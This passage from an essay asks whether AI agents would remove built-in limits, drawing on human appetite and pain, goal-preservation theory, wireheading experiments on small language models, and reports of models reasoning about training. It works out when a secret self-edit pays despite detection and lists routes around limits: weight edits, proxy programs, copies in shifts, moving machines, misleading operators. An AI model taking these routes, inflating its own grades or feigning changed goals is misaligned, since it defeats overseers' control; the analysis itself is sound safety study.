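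Frankfurt's distinction also applies to trained tiredness. When the research agent's drive to stop conflicts with its goal of finishing its experiments, its preference about what kind of agent to be determines which one it would remove if it could. It would weaken its urge to continue if it prefers to be an agent that stops on time, and remove the tiredness if it prefers to be one that finishes experiments. An agent with no such preferences follows whichever motive is stronger at the time. Frankfurt calls this kind of agent a "wanton", and the grid-world agent that presses a button to avoid interruption is a clear example.

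The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only another desire. A person who can feel alienated from a craving can also feel alienated from his wish to be rid of it, so Frankfurt has to explain why the higher desire should count as the person's own. The same objection applies to an AI trained to approve of its limits, since that approval would be one more trained tendency. In practice, it may be enough that the approval is stable and guides what the system does.

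### Why some drives are hard to remove

Blocking one appetite signal with a drug rarely eliminates hunger, because the brain still receives others. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which stimulates appetite, while fat tissue releases leptin, which reduces it. The sight and taste of food also affect appetite.

The body also compensates for weight loss by burning less energy. Fothergill, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent metabolic adaptation 6 years after "The Biggest Loser" competition*, examined 14 former contestants from an American television show in which people competed to lose weight through diet and hard exercise. They had lost an average of 58.3 kg during the 30-week competition and regained 41.0 kg of it within six years. By then their bodies at rest burned 704 fewer kilocalories a day than before the show. Changes in body size and age explained only about 205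 of these. The other 499, about the energy in a modest meal, came from a further slowing of their metabolism.

The data don't support the conclusion that the slowdown caused the regain. The contestants whose metabolism had slowed most by the end of the show did not regain more weight. At six years, those who had kept the most weight off showed the most slowing, so the body may compensate more when a person makes a greater effort to keep weight off.

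The effect was also unusually large. *Dietary and Behavioral Strategies for Weight Loss and Weight Loss Maintenance* (2025) describes a study in which nine weeks of weight loss slowed energy use by about 100 kilocalories a day, but the slowing disappeared within a year. Hall, who had worked on the contestant study, later proposed in *Energy compensation and metabolic adaptation* (2022) that exercise was responsible. The contestants kept up very high levels of activity, and their bodies may have compensated by using less energy at rest. Either way, a large change to one part of the system affected another part that nobody had tried to alter.

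Drives can also share parts with other functions, as an experiment on mice shows. AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, become active when an animal needs food. Luquet and colleagues (2005) engineered mice so that a toxin would kill these cells but spare their neighbours. Adult mice given the toxin stopped eating and starved within days, but mice that lost the cells as newborns grew up eating almost normally.

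The newborns evidently developed another way to control how much they ate, which the adults could not do in time. Wu and colleagues (2009) found that AgRP neurons also normally inhibit the parabrachial nucleus, a brain region that handles signals of sickness and pain and can shut down eating. When the adults lost these neurons, the region became overactive. Mice given a drug that restored the inhibition there kept eating. An engineer who thought of AgRP neurons simply as the hunger switch would have expected their loss to make the mice less hungry, and would not have predicted that it would leave them unable to eat.

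In 2023, however, Cai and colleagues reported in *AgRP neurons are not indispensable for body weight maintenance in adult mice* that adult animals could manage without these cells. Whether an animal has time to adjust may therefore depend on how, or how quickly, the cells are removed. That makes it even harder to use a part's usual function to predict what will happen when it is removed.

In *Two subsystems*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a more general explanation of why people can't simply think their drives away. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its output is useless at the start of life, and it acquires its knowledge and skills from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains circuits that genes specify in advance. It sends the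 learning subsystem reward signals that make some things attractive and others unpleasant. It can also act on its own, as in vomiting.

In this picture, a person can know everything about hunger and still be hungry, because that knowledge is in the learning subsystem, while the circuits that produce hunger are elsewhere and have no access to ideas such as a diet. According to Byrnes, when food runs short, the steering subsystem produces the sensation of hunger, makes getting food more rewarding, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. A dieter can refuse to act on the sensation, but the other effects will still happen.

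People can act on the steering subsystem from outside, through surgery or injected drugs. They use the learning subsystem to invent the treatment and the body to deliver it. The two-part division is a simplification, and Byrnes acknowledges that it resembles the discredited theory of a "reptilian brain" beneath a rational one, though he rejects that theory's account of how the brain evolved. The point about hunger holds even if the division is too simple. Willpower alone rarely keeps weight off for long, while a weekly injection works for as long as the patient takes it.

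### When overriding a drive is cheap

Surgery that blunted hunger lengthened lives, if the Swedish figures are right, but the inability to feel pain shortens them. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) propose a rule of thumb for predicting whether a supposed improvement to the human body will help, which is to ask why evolution has not already made it. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

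Changing an evolved drive can benefit people when their circumstances differ from those in which it evolved. For most of human history food was scarce, and a strong appetite kept people alive. In a rich country today, the same appetite can make them ill, so reducing it is plausibly a gain. People can also benefit when they want something different from what evolution selected for. Contraception defeats the evolutionary function of sex, and most people who use it don't regret that. Evolution may also have been unable to reach a better design, because it works by small steps and with the materials that living things can make.

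None of these answers fits pain. Knives and hot coals do the same damage they always did, and a child who can't feel pain has nothing to replace the warning it gives. The cyclist on methylphenidate has a similar problem, since a core temperature above 40 °C is as dangerous now as it was for prehistoric hunters. Circumstances do change in an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist monitors the patient's heart and breathing, so the patient can safely feel nothing for a few hours.

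The rule is only a guide to where to look. Stories about what a trait did for our ancestors are easy to invent and hard to check, and the rule can't be used to estimate how large a hidden drawback will be.

The comparison also has to change before it can apply to an AI, because evolution did not put the limits there. A human drive survived because it helped the animal that had it, or at least that animal's genes, but a designer may add a limit entirely for other people's benefit. The effect of removing a limit therefore depends on whether it also helps the system itself. The research agent could lose its eight-hour cap without any harm to its work, but removing the slowdown that protects a hot processor could ruin the processor. That second limit protects the system as pain protects a body. Many overrides of human drives harm the body, but a designer can't count on similar harm to an AI unless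 the limit and the system's abilities really do depend on each other.

### Bodies and machines

An AI has one large advantage over a surgical patient. Its weights and code are files, so somebody with access to them can change a copy, test it, and delete it if it fails. Restoring a file from a backup takes minutes. Luquet and colleagues' adult mice had no second attempt. People can reverse some of their own changes, but slowly and with more surgery. Arnetorp and colleagues report that 102 of the 2,007 patients in the Swedish study, about 5%, later had an operation to restore their normal anatomy.

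Easy trials would make bold changes less risky for an AI, but only as far as its tests are good. The boy in Pakistan could have passed any test of walking on coals. Many of the problems that follow an override appear late or in unusual conditions. People slowly regain weight after stopping semaglutide, and methylphenidate raised people's speed and body temperature in a warm room but not in a cool one. A modified AI could likewise do well on the tasks somebody checked and badly on others. It could keep the backup, but it would have to notice the problem before using it.

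Some limits in an AI, unlike hunger, also sit in one separable place. If someone with permission changes the session timer in Amazon's service for running agents, the rest of the software does not slow down to compensate, and no second timer appears later. Engineers can build in overlapping limits, but they have to do it on purpose. Byrnes similarly expects future AI systems to lack human-like hunger and pain unless researchers work out how these operate and persuade developers to include them. Tiredness instilled through training would be closer to a biological drive than a timer is, because training spreads it through weights that also serve other functions.

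An AI, however, has no automatic insight into its own weights, just as a person can't feel which neurons make him hungry, so it could accidentally damage other abilities while changing itself. Still, people developed semaglutide without a complete theory of appetite, by imitating a useful hormone and running many trials. A capable AI could also proceed by experiment, and it could run more experiments than a drug company can if it had enough computing power and a way to measure the results.

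Whether an AI would have the same opportunities to get around its limits depends largely on who controls the machine it runs on. People live in their own bodies and can always drink a milkshake after weight-loss surgery or skip a tablet. An AI in a company's data centre may be unable to read its own weights. Even if it had a modified copy of itself, it would need a processor to run it on, and the company may control all access to one. In that respect it resembles a patient whose partner watches every dose. Software can monitor more consistently than a partner because it can check every request at any hour. But somebody has to keep it switched on, and it has to check for the right things, just as weight-loss surgery failed to stop some patients from drinking their calories.

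## Would an AI that objects to a limit want to change itself?

An agent that objects to a limit would achieve its goals better without it. It could still have a good reason not to change itself, because removing the limit might also damage those goals. Theorists have argued since 2008 that a capable agent would protect its goals from change, but this argument gives it very little reason to protect a limit such as a timer.

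### Why an agent would protect its goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, illustrates the argument with a pill that makes people enjoy murder. A peaceful person would refuse the pill, however much enjoyment it would bring, because he judges it by the values he has before taking it. He doesn't want people killed, and he can foresee that he would kill people if he took it.

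Goal preservation is the tendency of a goal-directed agent to protect its present goals from change. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which lists several "drives", meaning tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. The word can mislead, because these drives are not urges like hunger. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares them to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most of their other aims.

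Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain why an AI that compares its current goal with a new one would nearly always favour the current one. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips considers switching to thumbtacks. It has not switched yet, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to.

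A self-modification can affect everything an agent does afterwards, so both improvements and mistakes may last. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), based on his paper, Omohundro therefore expects capable systems to study themselves closely and work out exactly what their goals are before they edit anything. His example is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through an accident or a malicious suggestion, and then works against everything it used to want.

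The argument applies only to an agent whose goals concern the future, because an agent that cares only about the next minute has no reason to mind what it will want tomorrow.

### A timer is not a goal

Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. He expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns. The agent has even less reason to preserve hardware and software that merely slow it down. If the research agent's final goal is to do as much research as possible, it will judge changes to itself by how much research would result. It would therefore refuse to become a poet but agree to have its eight-hour timer removed.

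*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) supports this with a simple mathematical model. In the model, an agent acts in a world divided into regions and holds a pool of resources, meaning anything that makes further actions possible. Having more resources never reduces its options. If an action would add to the pool without any lasting loss, only the agent's goals could give it a reason to pass that action up. Extra hours of running time count as a resource under this definition.

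In the model, resources have value to an agent only if its best plan requires them. An agent with a two-hour task therefore has no reason to remove an eight-hour limit, because it would gain nothing from a ninth hour.

The agent might keep or remove its trained tiredness, depending on its final goals. If stopping after eight hours has become one of those goals, the agent has reason to preserve it along with its research goal. If tiredness works against its final goals, the agent has the same reason to remove it as it has to remove a timer. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an AI with a drive like curiosity might decide on reflection that it would rather not have one, and replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of information. The research agent could likewise replace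 tiredness with a calculation of when rest is useful. The page also notes that current AIs can't remake themselves at will, because they don't understand their own weights.

### Three agents that can edit themselves

Everitt and colleagues expressed the argument for goal preservation mathematically and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they studied. The agents differ in their value functions, which estimate how much utility will follow from each choice. Each agent picks the choice with the highest estimate.

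A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have at that moment. Everitt and colleagues describe one that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it submit a command that changes its utility function so that every situation scores 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If ordinary play earns an average of 0.5 per step, playing on is worth only 5, so the agent submits the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that an edit of this kind is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. Afterwards, the agent's utility no longer depends on chess. In the worst case, it acts only to survive and keep receiving its perfect score, though it might instead be indifferent to being switched off.

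A realistic agent scores the future with its current utility function and correctly predicts how an edited version of itself would behave. It predicts that a version that scores 1 for everything would stop trying to win. If careless play would earn 0.1 per step by its current utility function, the edit is worth 1 in total and ordinary play is worth 5, so the agent declines the edit. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a perfectly realistic agent modifies itself, the new version will serve the original goals just as well.

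An ignorant agent also judges outcomes by its present goals, but it predicts the future as if its edits to itself won't affect its later choices. It therefore rates two edits equally if they differ only in what they do to the agent. It neither seeks nor avoids changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself will usually build an ignorant agent.

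The proof about realistic agents depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know exactly what every edit would do, always find the best choice, and neither like nor dislike editing as such. Nobody else can be able to change its goals back. Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any edit at any time, because an agent that refuses harmful edits when every edit is available should also refuse them when few are.

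The paper calls self-modification "harmless" for a realistic agent, meaning harmless to the agent's original goals. Nothing in its model corresponds to a timer. An edit can change how the agent chooses or what it values, but not how much time it has. In the model's terms, disabling a timer would be an ordinary action in the world, like moving a chess piece, and a realistic agent would do it if that best served its goals.

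Forced exploration is the nearest thing in the paper to a built-in limit. Designers sometimes make a learning agent take some random actions so that it doesn't settle on a mistaken picture of its world. These actions usually reduce the agent's utility, and Everitt and colleagues accept that a realistic agent might modify itself to stop taking them. They also expect such an agent to resist designers who try to correct a badly chosen goal, which is a failure of corrigibility.

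### What each agent would do about the cap

If the limit were a timer in the chip or a cap in the runtime, the realistic research agent would leave its research goal unchanged but remove the limit if that led to more research. The ignorant agent could also see the benefit of extra hours, but it would be careless about the edit's other effects on it.

The hedonistic agent might drop the research goal and give itself a perfect score. Whether it would still object to the cap depends on when it receives that score. If it receives a score of 1 for every hour it runs, a 24-hour day is worth three times as much as an eight-hour day, so it would still object to the cap after it had stopped caring about research.

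Whether the realistic agent would want to remove its tiredness depends on whether the tiredness is part of its goals. Suppose a ninth hour of research is worth 6 to the agent, and its utility function subtracts 10 for working while tired. The ninth hour then scores −4, so the agent stops. If it deleted the tiredness term, its later self would work the ninth hour, which is still worth −4 under its present goals, so it keeps the term. But training might instead have produced a habit of winding down that isn't part of the agent's goals. The ninth hour would then be worth the full 6, and the agent would remove the habit if it could.

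### Wireheading

By wireheading, the agent could relieve its tiredness without resting or deleting anything: it would overwrite its stored energy level. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trace the name to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

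Whether an AI would want to change itself to escape a limit depends on what its goal refers to. Omohundro imagines a chess machine with a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can simply increase the number, but that wouldn't help if its goal is to win games. Similarly, an agent could remove its tiredness by editing a stored value if tiredness is defined by a stored energy level, but not if it is defined by the hours the agent has actually worked.

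Everitt and colleagues distinguish a hedonistic agent, which changes its goal, from a wireheading agent, which keeps its goal and corrupts the evidence about how well it is doing. Their proof does not protect against wireheading. For example, a realistic chess agent rewarded through the chess program might keep its utility function but alter the program to reward it when it loses.

Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent that wireheads is still preserving its goal. They argue that the designers were wrong about what the goal was, and that the agent wanted a high number all along. This is convincing for an agent with a clearly defined goal, but less useful to someone training a neural network, who has to find out which goal the training has produced.

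Africa and Ting tested a simple form of wireheading on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories, then graded their own answers between 0 and 1. In one version of the training, that grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

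When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside and Llama did not grade itself. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade had no effect, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Models that wireheaded did not always neglect the task. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right.

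A short proof in the paper shows that if a grade of 1 is always available and honest work earns at most r on average, inflating the grade earns at least 1 − r more than honest work on average. At r = 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8.

These models did not need to plan anything, because training strengthened whatever earned reward. The experiment covers only small models and a very easy form of cheating. But trained tiredness would have the same weakness if the agent reported its own energy level, since training could teach it to always report 100. A clock outside the agent's control would avoid that.

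### When an agent misjudges an edit

Real agents make mistakes, and the whisky world of Leike and colleagues is a simple example of how one about self-modification can arise. The whisky is worth 5 points, the gold is worth 50, and each step subtracts 1. If a sober agent reaches the gold in 10 steps, it scores 50 − 10 = 40. An agent that drinks the whisky acts at random most of the time, so if it needs 60 steps, it scores 5 + 50 − 60 = −5.

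Some learning methods, called off-policy, estimate the value of the best route as if the agent could follow it perfectly. Such an agent expects 5 + 50 − 10 = 45 from drinking, so it drinks. On-policy methods learn from what the agent actually does, including its stumbling, and can learn to avoid the flask. But the agent has to get drunk repeatedly to learn this, and although the simulation restarts it sober each time, an AI that edits its only working copy might not get to start again.

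Small mistakes can also grow. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent and dropped the assumption that it always finds the best choice. Their agent accepts any choice whose value is within a small amount, ε, of the best. They calculated how much future value it could lose by step t, compared with what it could still have achieved:

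largest loss at step t = ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss can be at most 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.7 at step 50, and 10 by step 67.

Discounting causes the growth. At the first step, a loss of 1.7 at step 50 counts as only 0.01, so the agent may accept an edit that leads to it. An agent that can't edit itself would make a new choice at step 50, which would again be within 0.01 of the best. The edited agent may no longer have the goals or the judgment to choose that well. A more impatient agent deteriorates faster because it gives distant losses even less weight.

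Other flaws did not compound in this way. Under Tětek and colleagues' formulas, an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs can cause a loss of up to about 1.7, and an error of 0.01 in its goals a loss of up to 0.2, but neither loss grows with time. An agent that chooses perfectly given slightly wrong beliefs has no reason to make itself worse by its own standards.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will decline so badly. They assume that the agent can make any edit to itself and runs indefinitely, and that no person ever corrects it. The result still gives designers less reason to rely on goal preservation, because an agent that starts with good goals and edits itself often could lose them without ever choosing to. An agent that knows it is fallible also has a reason to edit itself as little as possible.

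### When is an edit worth the risk?

The research agent can weigh these risks against the gain. Suppose an hour of work is worth 1, so a day under the cap is worth 8 and a day without it is worth 24. The edit has a probability p of ruining the agent's goals, in which case its later work is worth nothing. Editing is better than leaving the cap alone when

24 × (1 − p) > 8

This is true whenever p is below two thirds, so an agent that maximises expected value would accept a 60% chance of ruining itself to triple its working day.

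An agent ruined by a failed edit might, like Omohundro's book-burner, work against its old goals instead of doing nothing. If it did so all day, the failed edit would be worth −24, and the threshold would fall to one third.

The operators might also notice the edit before the agent has gained anything from it. Let q be the probability that they do. If they then switch the agent off for good, editing is worth 24 × (1 − p) × (1 − q). If they only put the cap back, an agent whose goals survived the edit still gets its usual 8 hours. The possibility of being caught changes the highest risk of ruin that the agent would accept, as follows.

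| Chance of being caught | If caught, the agent is switched off | If caught, the cap returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 56% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 67% | 0% | 40% |
| 90% | It never edits | 17% |

Detection therefore deters the agent much more when getting caught leaves it worse off than not trying. If the operators only restore the cap, an agent that is sure its goals would survive loses nothing by trying, so even a 90% chance of detection won't stop it.

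The value of p depends mostly on where the limit is. Disabling a timer leaves the weights alone, so p is close to zero and the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of detection. Removing trained tiredness means changing weights that also hold the agent's goals and skills, so p could be large. The agent could lower p by testing a modified copy first, if it had somewhere to run one.

The agent could also ask its operators to lift the cap. If they would agree one time in four and otherwise leave things as they are, asking is worth 8 + 16/4 = 12. Even with no chance of getting caught, the agent would then prefer a secret edit only if p were below one half.

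### Fear of the improved version

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would choose not to. He starts from the usual reasons to worry about a powerful AI: its goals may conflict with its maker's, it will tend to seek resources and protect itself, and its maker has no reliable way to give it the right goals. Salib argues that these reasons apply equally when the maker is another AI.

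Copying an AI's goal into its successor may not help. If an AI wants to maximise the paperclips it makes itself, and builds a better machine with the same goal, the two will compete for metal. Giving both machines a single shared reward doesn't solve the problem either, because training often produces goals that only resemble what it rewards. Salib cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A paperclip AI might come to value bending metal, then train a successor that values casting it. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure because it didn't value bending metal.

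Salib also argues that recognising this danger is easier than improving an AI, which is easier than making the improved AI share its maker's goals. An AI would therefore see the danger before it could do anything about it, and would wait. Salib predicts that progress will pause at roughly human ability if the decision is left to the AIs. Progress driven by human developers would not refute that prediction.

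The argument gives an AI a reason to be cautious, but the worked decision shows that a cautious AI might still change itself. For a threefold gain, the agent would accept a risk of up to two thirds. For a 10% gain, it would accept only about 9%, since 1.1 × (1 − p) has to exceed 1, where p is the risk. So Salib's AI should turn down small improvements with uncertain effects, but it may still accept the risk for a large one. Salib mentions that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, but a model that can explain a risk does not necessarily act on it.

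The argument also depends on what the AI changes. Salib himself calls faster hardware a relatively limited and low-risk form of self-improvement, though he cautions that building chips would attract attention and that an AI running at very high speed might develop new priorities. Neither concern has much bearing on the eight-hour cap, because disabling a timer doesn't require building chips or change the agent's speed or weights.

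Salib's reasoning applies much more strongly to trained tiredness. To remove it, the agent would have to retrain itself, and it can't check whether its goals survived by reading its weights. Copies are an intermediate case. A copy that works at night would help a research agent that wants research to get done, but it would compete for computing time with one that wants to do the research itself.

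### When an agent would change its goals on purpose

Most exceptions to goal preservation involve other agents. Bostrom and Omohundro both mention an agent that simplifies its goals to save storage, and one that has goals about its own goals. Bostrom also points out that people who decide to have a child often expect to start valuing the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children beforehand.

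Miller and colleagues study cases where dealing with others gives an agent a reason to change its goals. They identify three conditions that must usually hold: the agent expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of what it wants.

An agent can sometimes serve its old goals better by giving them up, because other people or machines may respond to the goals themselves. If only its behaviour mattered, a paperclip maximiser could adopt whatever behaviour led to more paperclips and keep its goal. But suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would visibly hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, because the other prefers $20 to nothing. It gains by really having that preference, as long as the other agent can see it. If both agents have it, they both get nothing.

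The same reasoning could lead an agent to adopt a limit. Suppose the operators will retire the research agent unless it comes to want to stop after eight hours, and they can check whether it does. Working eight hours a day produces more research than being retired, so the agent has a reason to make the cap one of its goals. It would then try to preserve the cap along with its other goals.

The weak point is checking whether the agent has really changed its goals. An agent that could fool the operators would get 24 hours instead of 8, and Miller and colleagues recognise that pretending to change is better for the agent than changing, if the pretence works. They also discuss an AI that really changes its goals but hides a program that will later change them back. Operators would find it hard to rule out either trick in a neural network, because nobody can simply read its goals from the weights.

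A series of such bargains can also leave an AI opposed to its original goal. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their new shared goal, the extra thumbtacks make up for having no paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser has willingly accepted both changes and now opposes paperclips.

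### Signs of goal protection in current models

Evidence that real models reason about protecting their goals is recent and limited. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported one case in October 2026. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in which the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training. It sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. The researchers had not tried to prompt this, and the test environments did not mention training.

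This kind of reasoning matters because a model with bad goals could use it to preserve those goals by behaving well during training, then act on them later. Højmark and Newman say that GLM-5.3 instead seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning, in which case it may have begun without any concern for future goals.

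Reasoning about training is also very different from removing a time limit or editing one's own weights, so the finding offers some support for goal preservation but almost none for the idea that current models want to be rid of their limits. A model could also get around a limit simply to finish a task. When the AI company Anthropic monitored its model Claude Mythos 5.1, it found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. A model like that might extend its own session because the user's job was unfinished.

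## What ways out does a built-in limit leave open?

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro concluded that trying to keep a capable system from improving itself was probably hopeless. Designers could put barriers in the operating system between the AI and its own machine code, but he expected a system with a good enough reason to change itself to treat these as "problems to solve".

Designers could instead make the system averse to change, so that it feels something like nausea at the thought of altering its own code. Omohundro expected this to fail too. The system could build other programs, which he called proxy agents, to do the computations it is averse to doing itself. Or it could add an interpreted layer, a program that takes its instructions from a file. It could then rewrite that file without changing its original code.

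This kind of revulsion fails because it applies to the act of altering code, while the benefit comes from the extra work, which the agent can get done another way. Suppose the research agent would gain 16 units of utility by working the 16 hours a day that its cap forbids, but its revulsion at altering its own code subtracts 20. It leaves its code alone, since 16 − 20 = −4. But if a proxy agent could do three quarters of the extra work, using one would add 12 units and cause no revulsion. The revulsion would preserve the limit only if it applied to the extra work, whoever did it. Omohundro's paper on the subject makes an exception for internal restrictions that designers formulate extremely carefully.

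### Motive, skill and access

The argument works only for a system that gains enough from removing the limit to justify the effort and risk, has the skill to find a way around it, and has access to whatever it would have to change. Omohundro assumed motive and skill, because he was writing about "truly intelligent and powerful" systems, but he said little about access. A skilled agent can sometimes gain more access, for example by finding a flaw in the software that confines it, but that would not help against a sealed timer.

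Benson-Tilsen and Soares called Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and in 2008 no AI existed that could have tested them. By May 2026, according to Wiblin, the AI evaluation organisation METR had concluded that models inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments. An AI would need roughly the same three things to remove a built-in limit, though running a small rogue deployment is a much smaller feat.

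### What the agent could change

The most direct way out is to change the limit itself. Changing a runtime cap may take only permission to edit one setting, with almost no skill or computing power. If the limit is a timer in the chip, someone has to alter or replace the chip. Trained tiredness has no setting to edit, because training spreads it through the weights.

To change its weights, an agent needs the file that holds them, processors to run the training, and tests to find out what else the training changed. A language model normally can't read its own weights, as Hintze explains in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), but an agent with access to a file system could copy them if the file is there. The agent would also have to get through the update path, the permissions and steps needed to put a changed model into use. Changing the weights would still leave the timer and the runtime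 cap working as before.

Adding a layer on top requires much less. A research agent already has permission to write and run programs, so before winding down it could leave an ordinary program to run experiments overnight. The program has no trained drives and doesn't get tired. But it needs the same processor as the agent, so the chip's timer stops both. It can also do only what the agent planned in advance, unless it calls the model again.

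A successor needs a machine to run on, and either a copy of the weights or the means to train new ones. Copying the weights is easy and exact, so the copy tires just as the original does. Hintze also tried having a model teach a new one from its own output. Even with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), this took billions of tokens (small pieces of text) and days of processor time, and the new model acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze considers the method infeasible for a large model for now. A successor taught this way might lack the tiredness, but it would probably lack some of the parent's skills too. Fine-tuning a copy might avoid that loss with one training run, but Hintze did not test it.

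Many models can already write the code for a very simple successor. Hintze asked nine leading models for a program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce itself, and five succeeded. The resulting models do nothing except reproduce, so this task is far simpler than building a capable research agent.

An AI could also influence its successor through its ordinary work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. It reports that lines of code per engineer per day rose eightfold, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An AI that helps write its successor's software doesn't need a secret machine to influence it, but its changes have to get past the reviewers.

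Moving to another machine requires a copy of the weights, a large enough computer, and a way to start the harness there.

Lastly, an AI could get an operator to loosen the limit. This takes no extra computing power, only access to someone with authority and the skill to persuade them. An agent that openly asks for a longer session and gets it has done nothing wrong, but one that misleads the operator has defeated the limit. Either way, it can gain only what the operator has the power to grant. One person may be able to extend a session in a minute, while retraining a model usually takes a team.

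The table applies these routes to the three versions of the eight-hour cap, assuming that the agent has the access each route requires.

| What the agent changes | Timer in the chip | Cap in the runtime | Trained tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | Stays unless someone alters the chip | Goes | Has no separate part to edit |
| The weights | Stays | Stays | Weakens or goes, perhaps with other abilities |
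| A layer on top | Stays | Stays if it covers programs the agent starts | Doesn't affect work that needs no model |
| A successor | Stays on each machine, but copies can work in shifts | Stays for each copy, but copies can work in shifts unless a scheduler adds up their hours | Stays in each exact copy, but copies can work in shifts |
| The machine | Stays behind | Stays behind unless the scheduler covers the new machine | Moves with the agent |
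| An operator's mind | Stays unless the operator provides another machine | Goes if the operator can edit it | Goes if the operator can have the model retrained |

Making the timer harder to break would not stop copies from working in shifts, because they can do that without breaking it. The designer would have to limit the number of copies or apply the time limit to their combined hours.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

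When designers discover that an agent has found a way around a limit, they will probably forbid that workaround. Arbital, a site that explains ideas in AI alignment, describes why this may not work in its entry *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If an agent chooses plans by their results and its best plan is forbidden, its next choice is likely to be a very similar plan that the ban doesn't cover.

Arbital gives an example in which each patch to an AI works only until the AI is capable enough to think of something else. The AI's goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for doing that, and it switches to cocaine. After they ban the known drugs, it starts looking for a new one, and later it considers paying humans to administer the heroin.

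The research agent could go through the same process. Suppose it values its plans by the hours of research they yield in a day: 24 for removing the runtime cap, 23 for running copies in shifts, 14 for leaving a program on overnight, and 8 for obeying. If the designers add a penalty of 100 for removing the cap, the agent switches to copies and loses only one hour. A penalty of a million would have the same effect, because the agent never incurs it. If they ban copies as well, it still gets 14 hours from the overnight program.

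Arbital limits the problem to agents that search for good results in a world too complicated for designers to list every alternative. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent. The problem also depends on designers being unable to specify exactly what they want. The eight-hour cap is as precise as a rule in noughts and crosses if it is written as "this chip stops after eight hours", but not if it is written as "the agent does no more than eight hours of research a day", because someone then has to decide whether to count an overnight program or the work of a colleague who follows the agent's notes.

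An AI blocked from one action may switch to a close substitute, much as businesses may respond to a ban on a profitable practice by moving to a nearly identical one that is still legal. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that the AI's substitute may be just as dangerous as the original.

Arbital recommends allowing an AI only approved kinds of action, instead of everything except what is banned. This suits a narrow system, such as one that only summarises papers. It helps less with the research agent, because the approved actions would have to include writing and running code, which permits an enormous number of plans.

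In a comment on the page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that trying to patch a maximiser was doomed, but expected sensible designers to avoid building AI that way. The reply was that other designs would probably end up maximising something too. Current language models don't settle the matter. Nobody gives them an explicit quantity to maximise, but reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well, so penalising one way around a limit could train a model to use another.

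### Robots that take in parts

None of these routes requires the AI to make new hardware, but an AI that could build its own body or chips could leave out the limits. The closest physical experiments so far involve much simpler machines.

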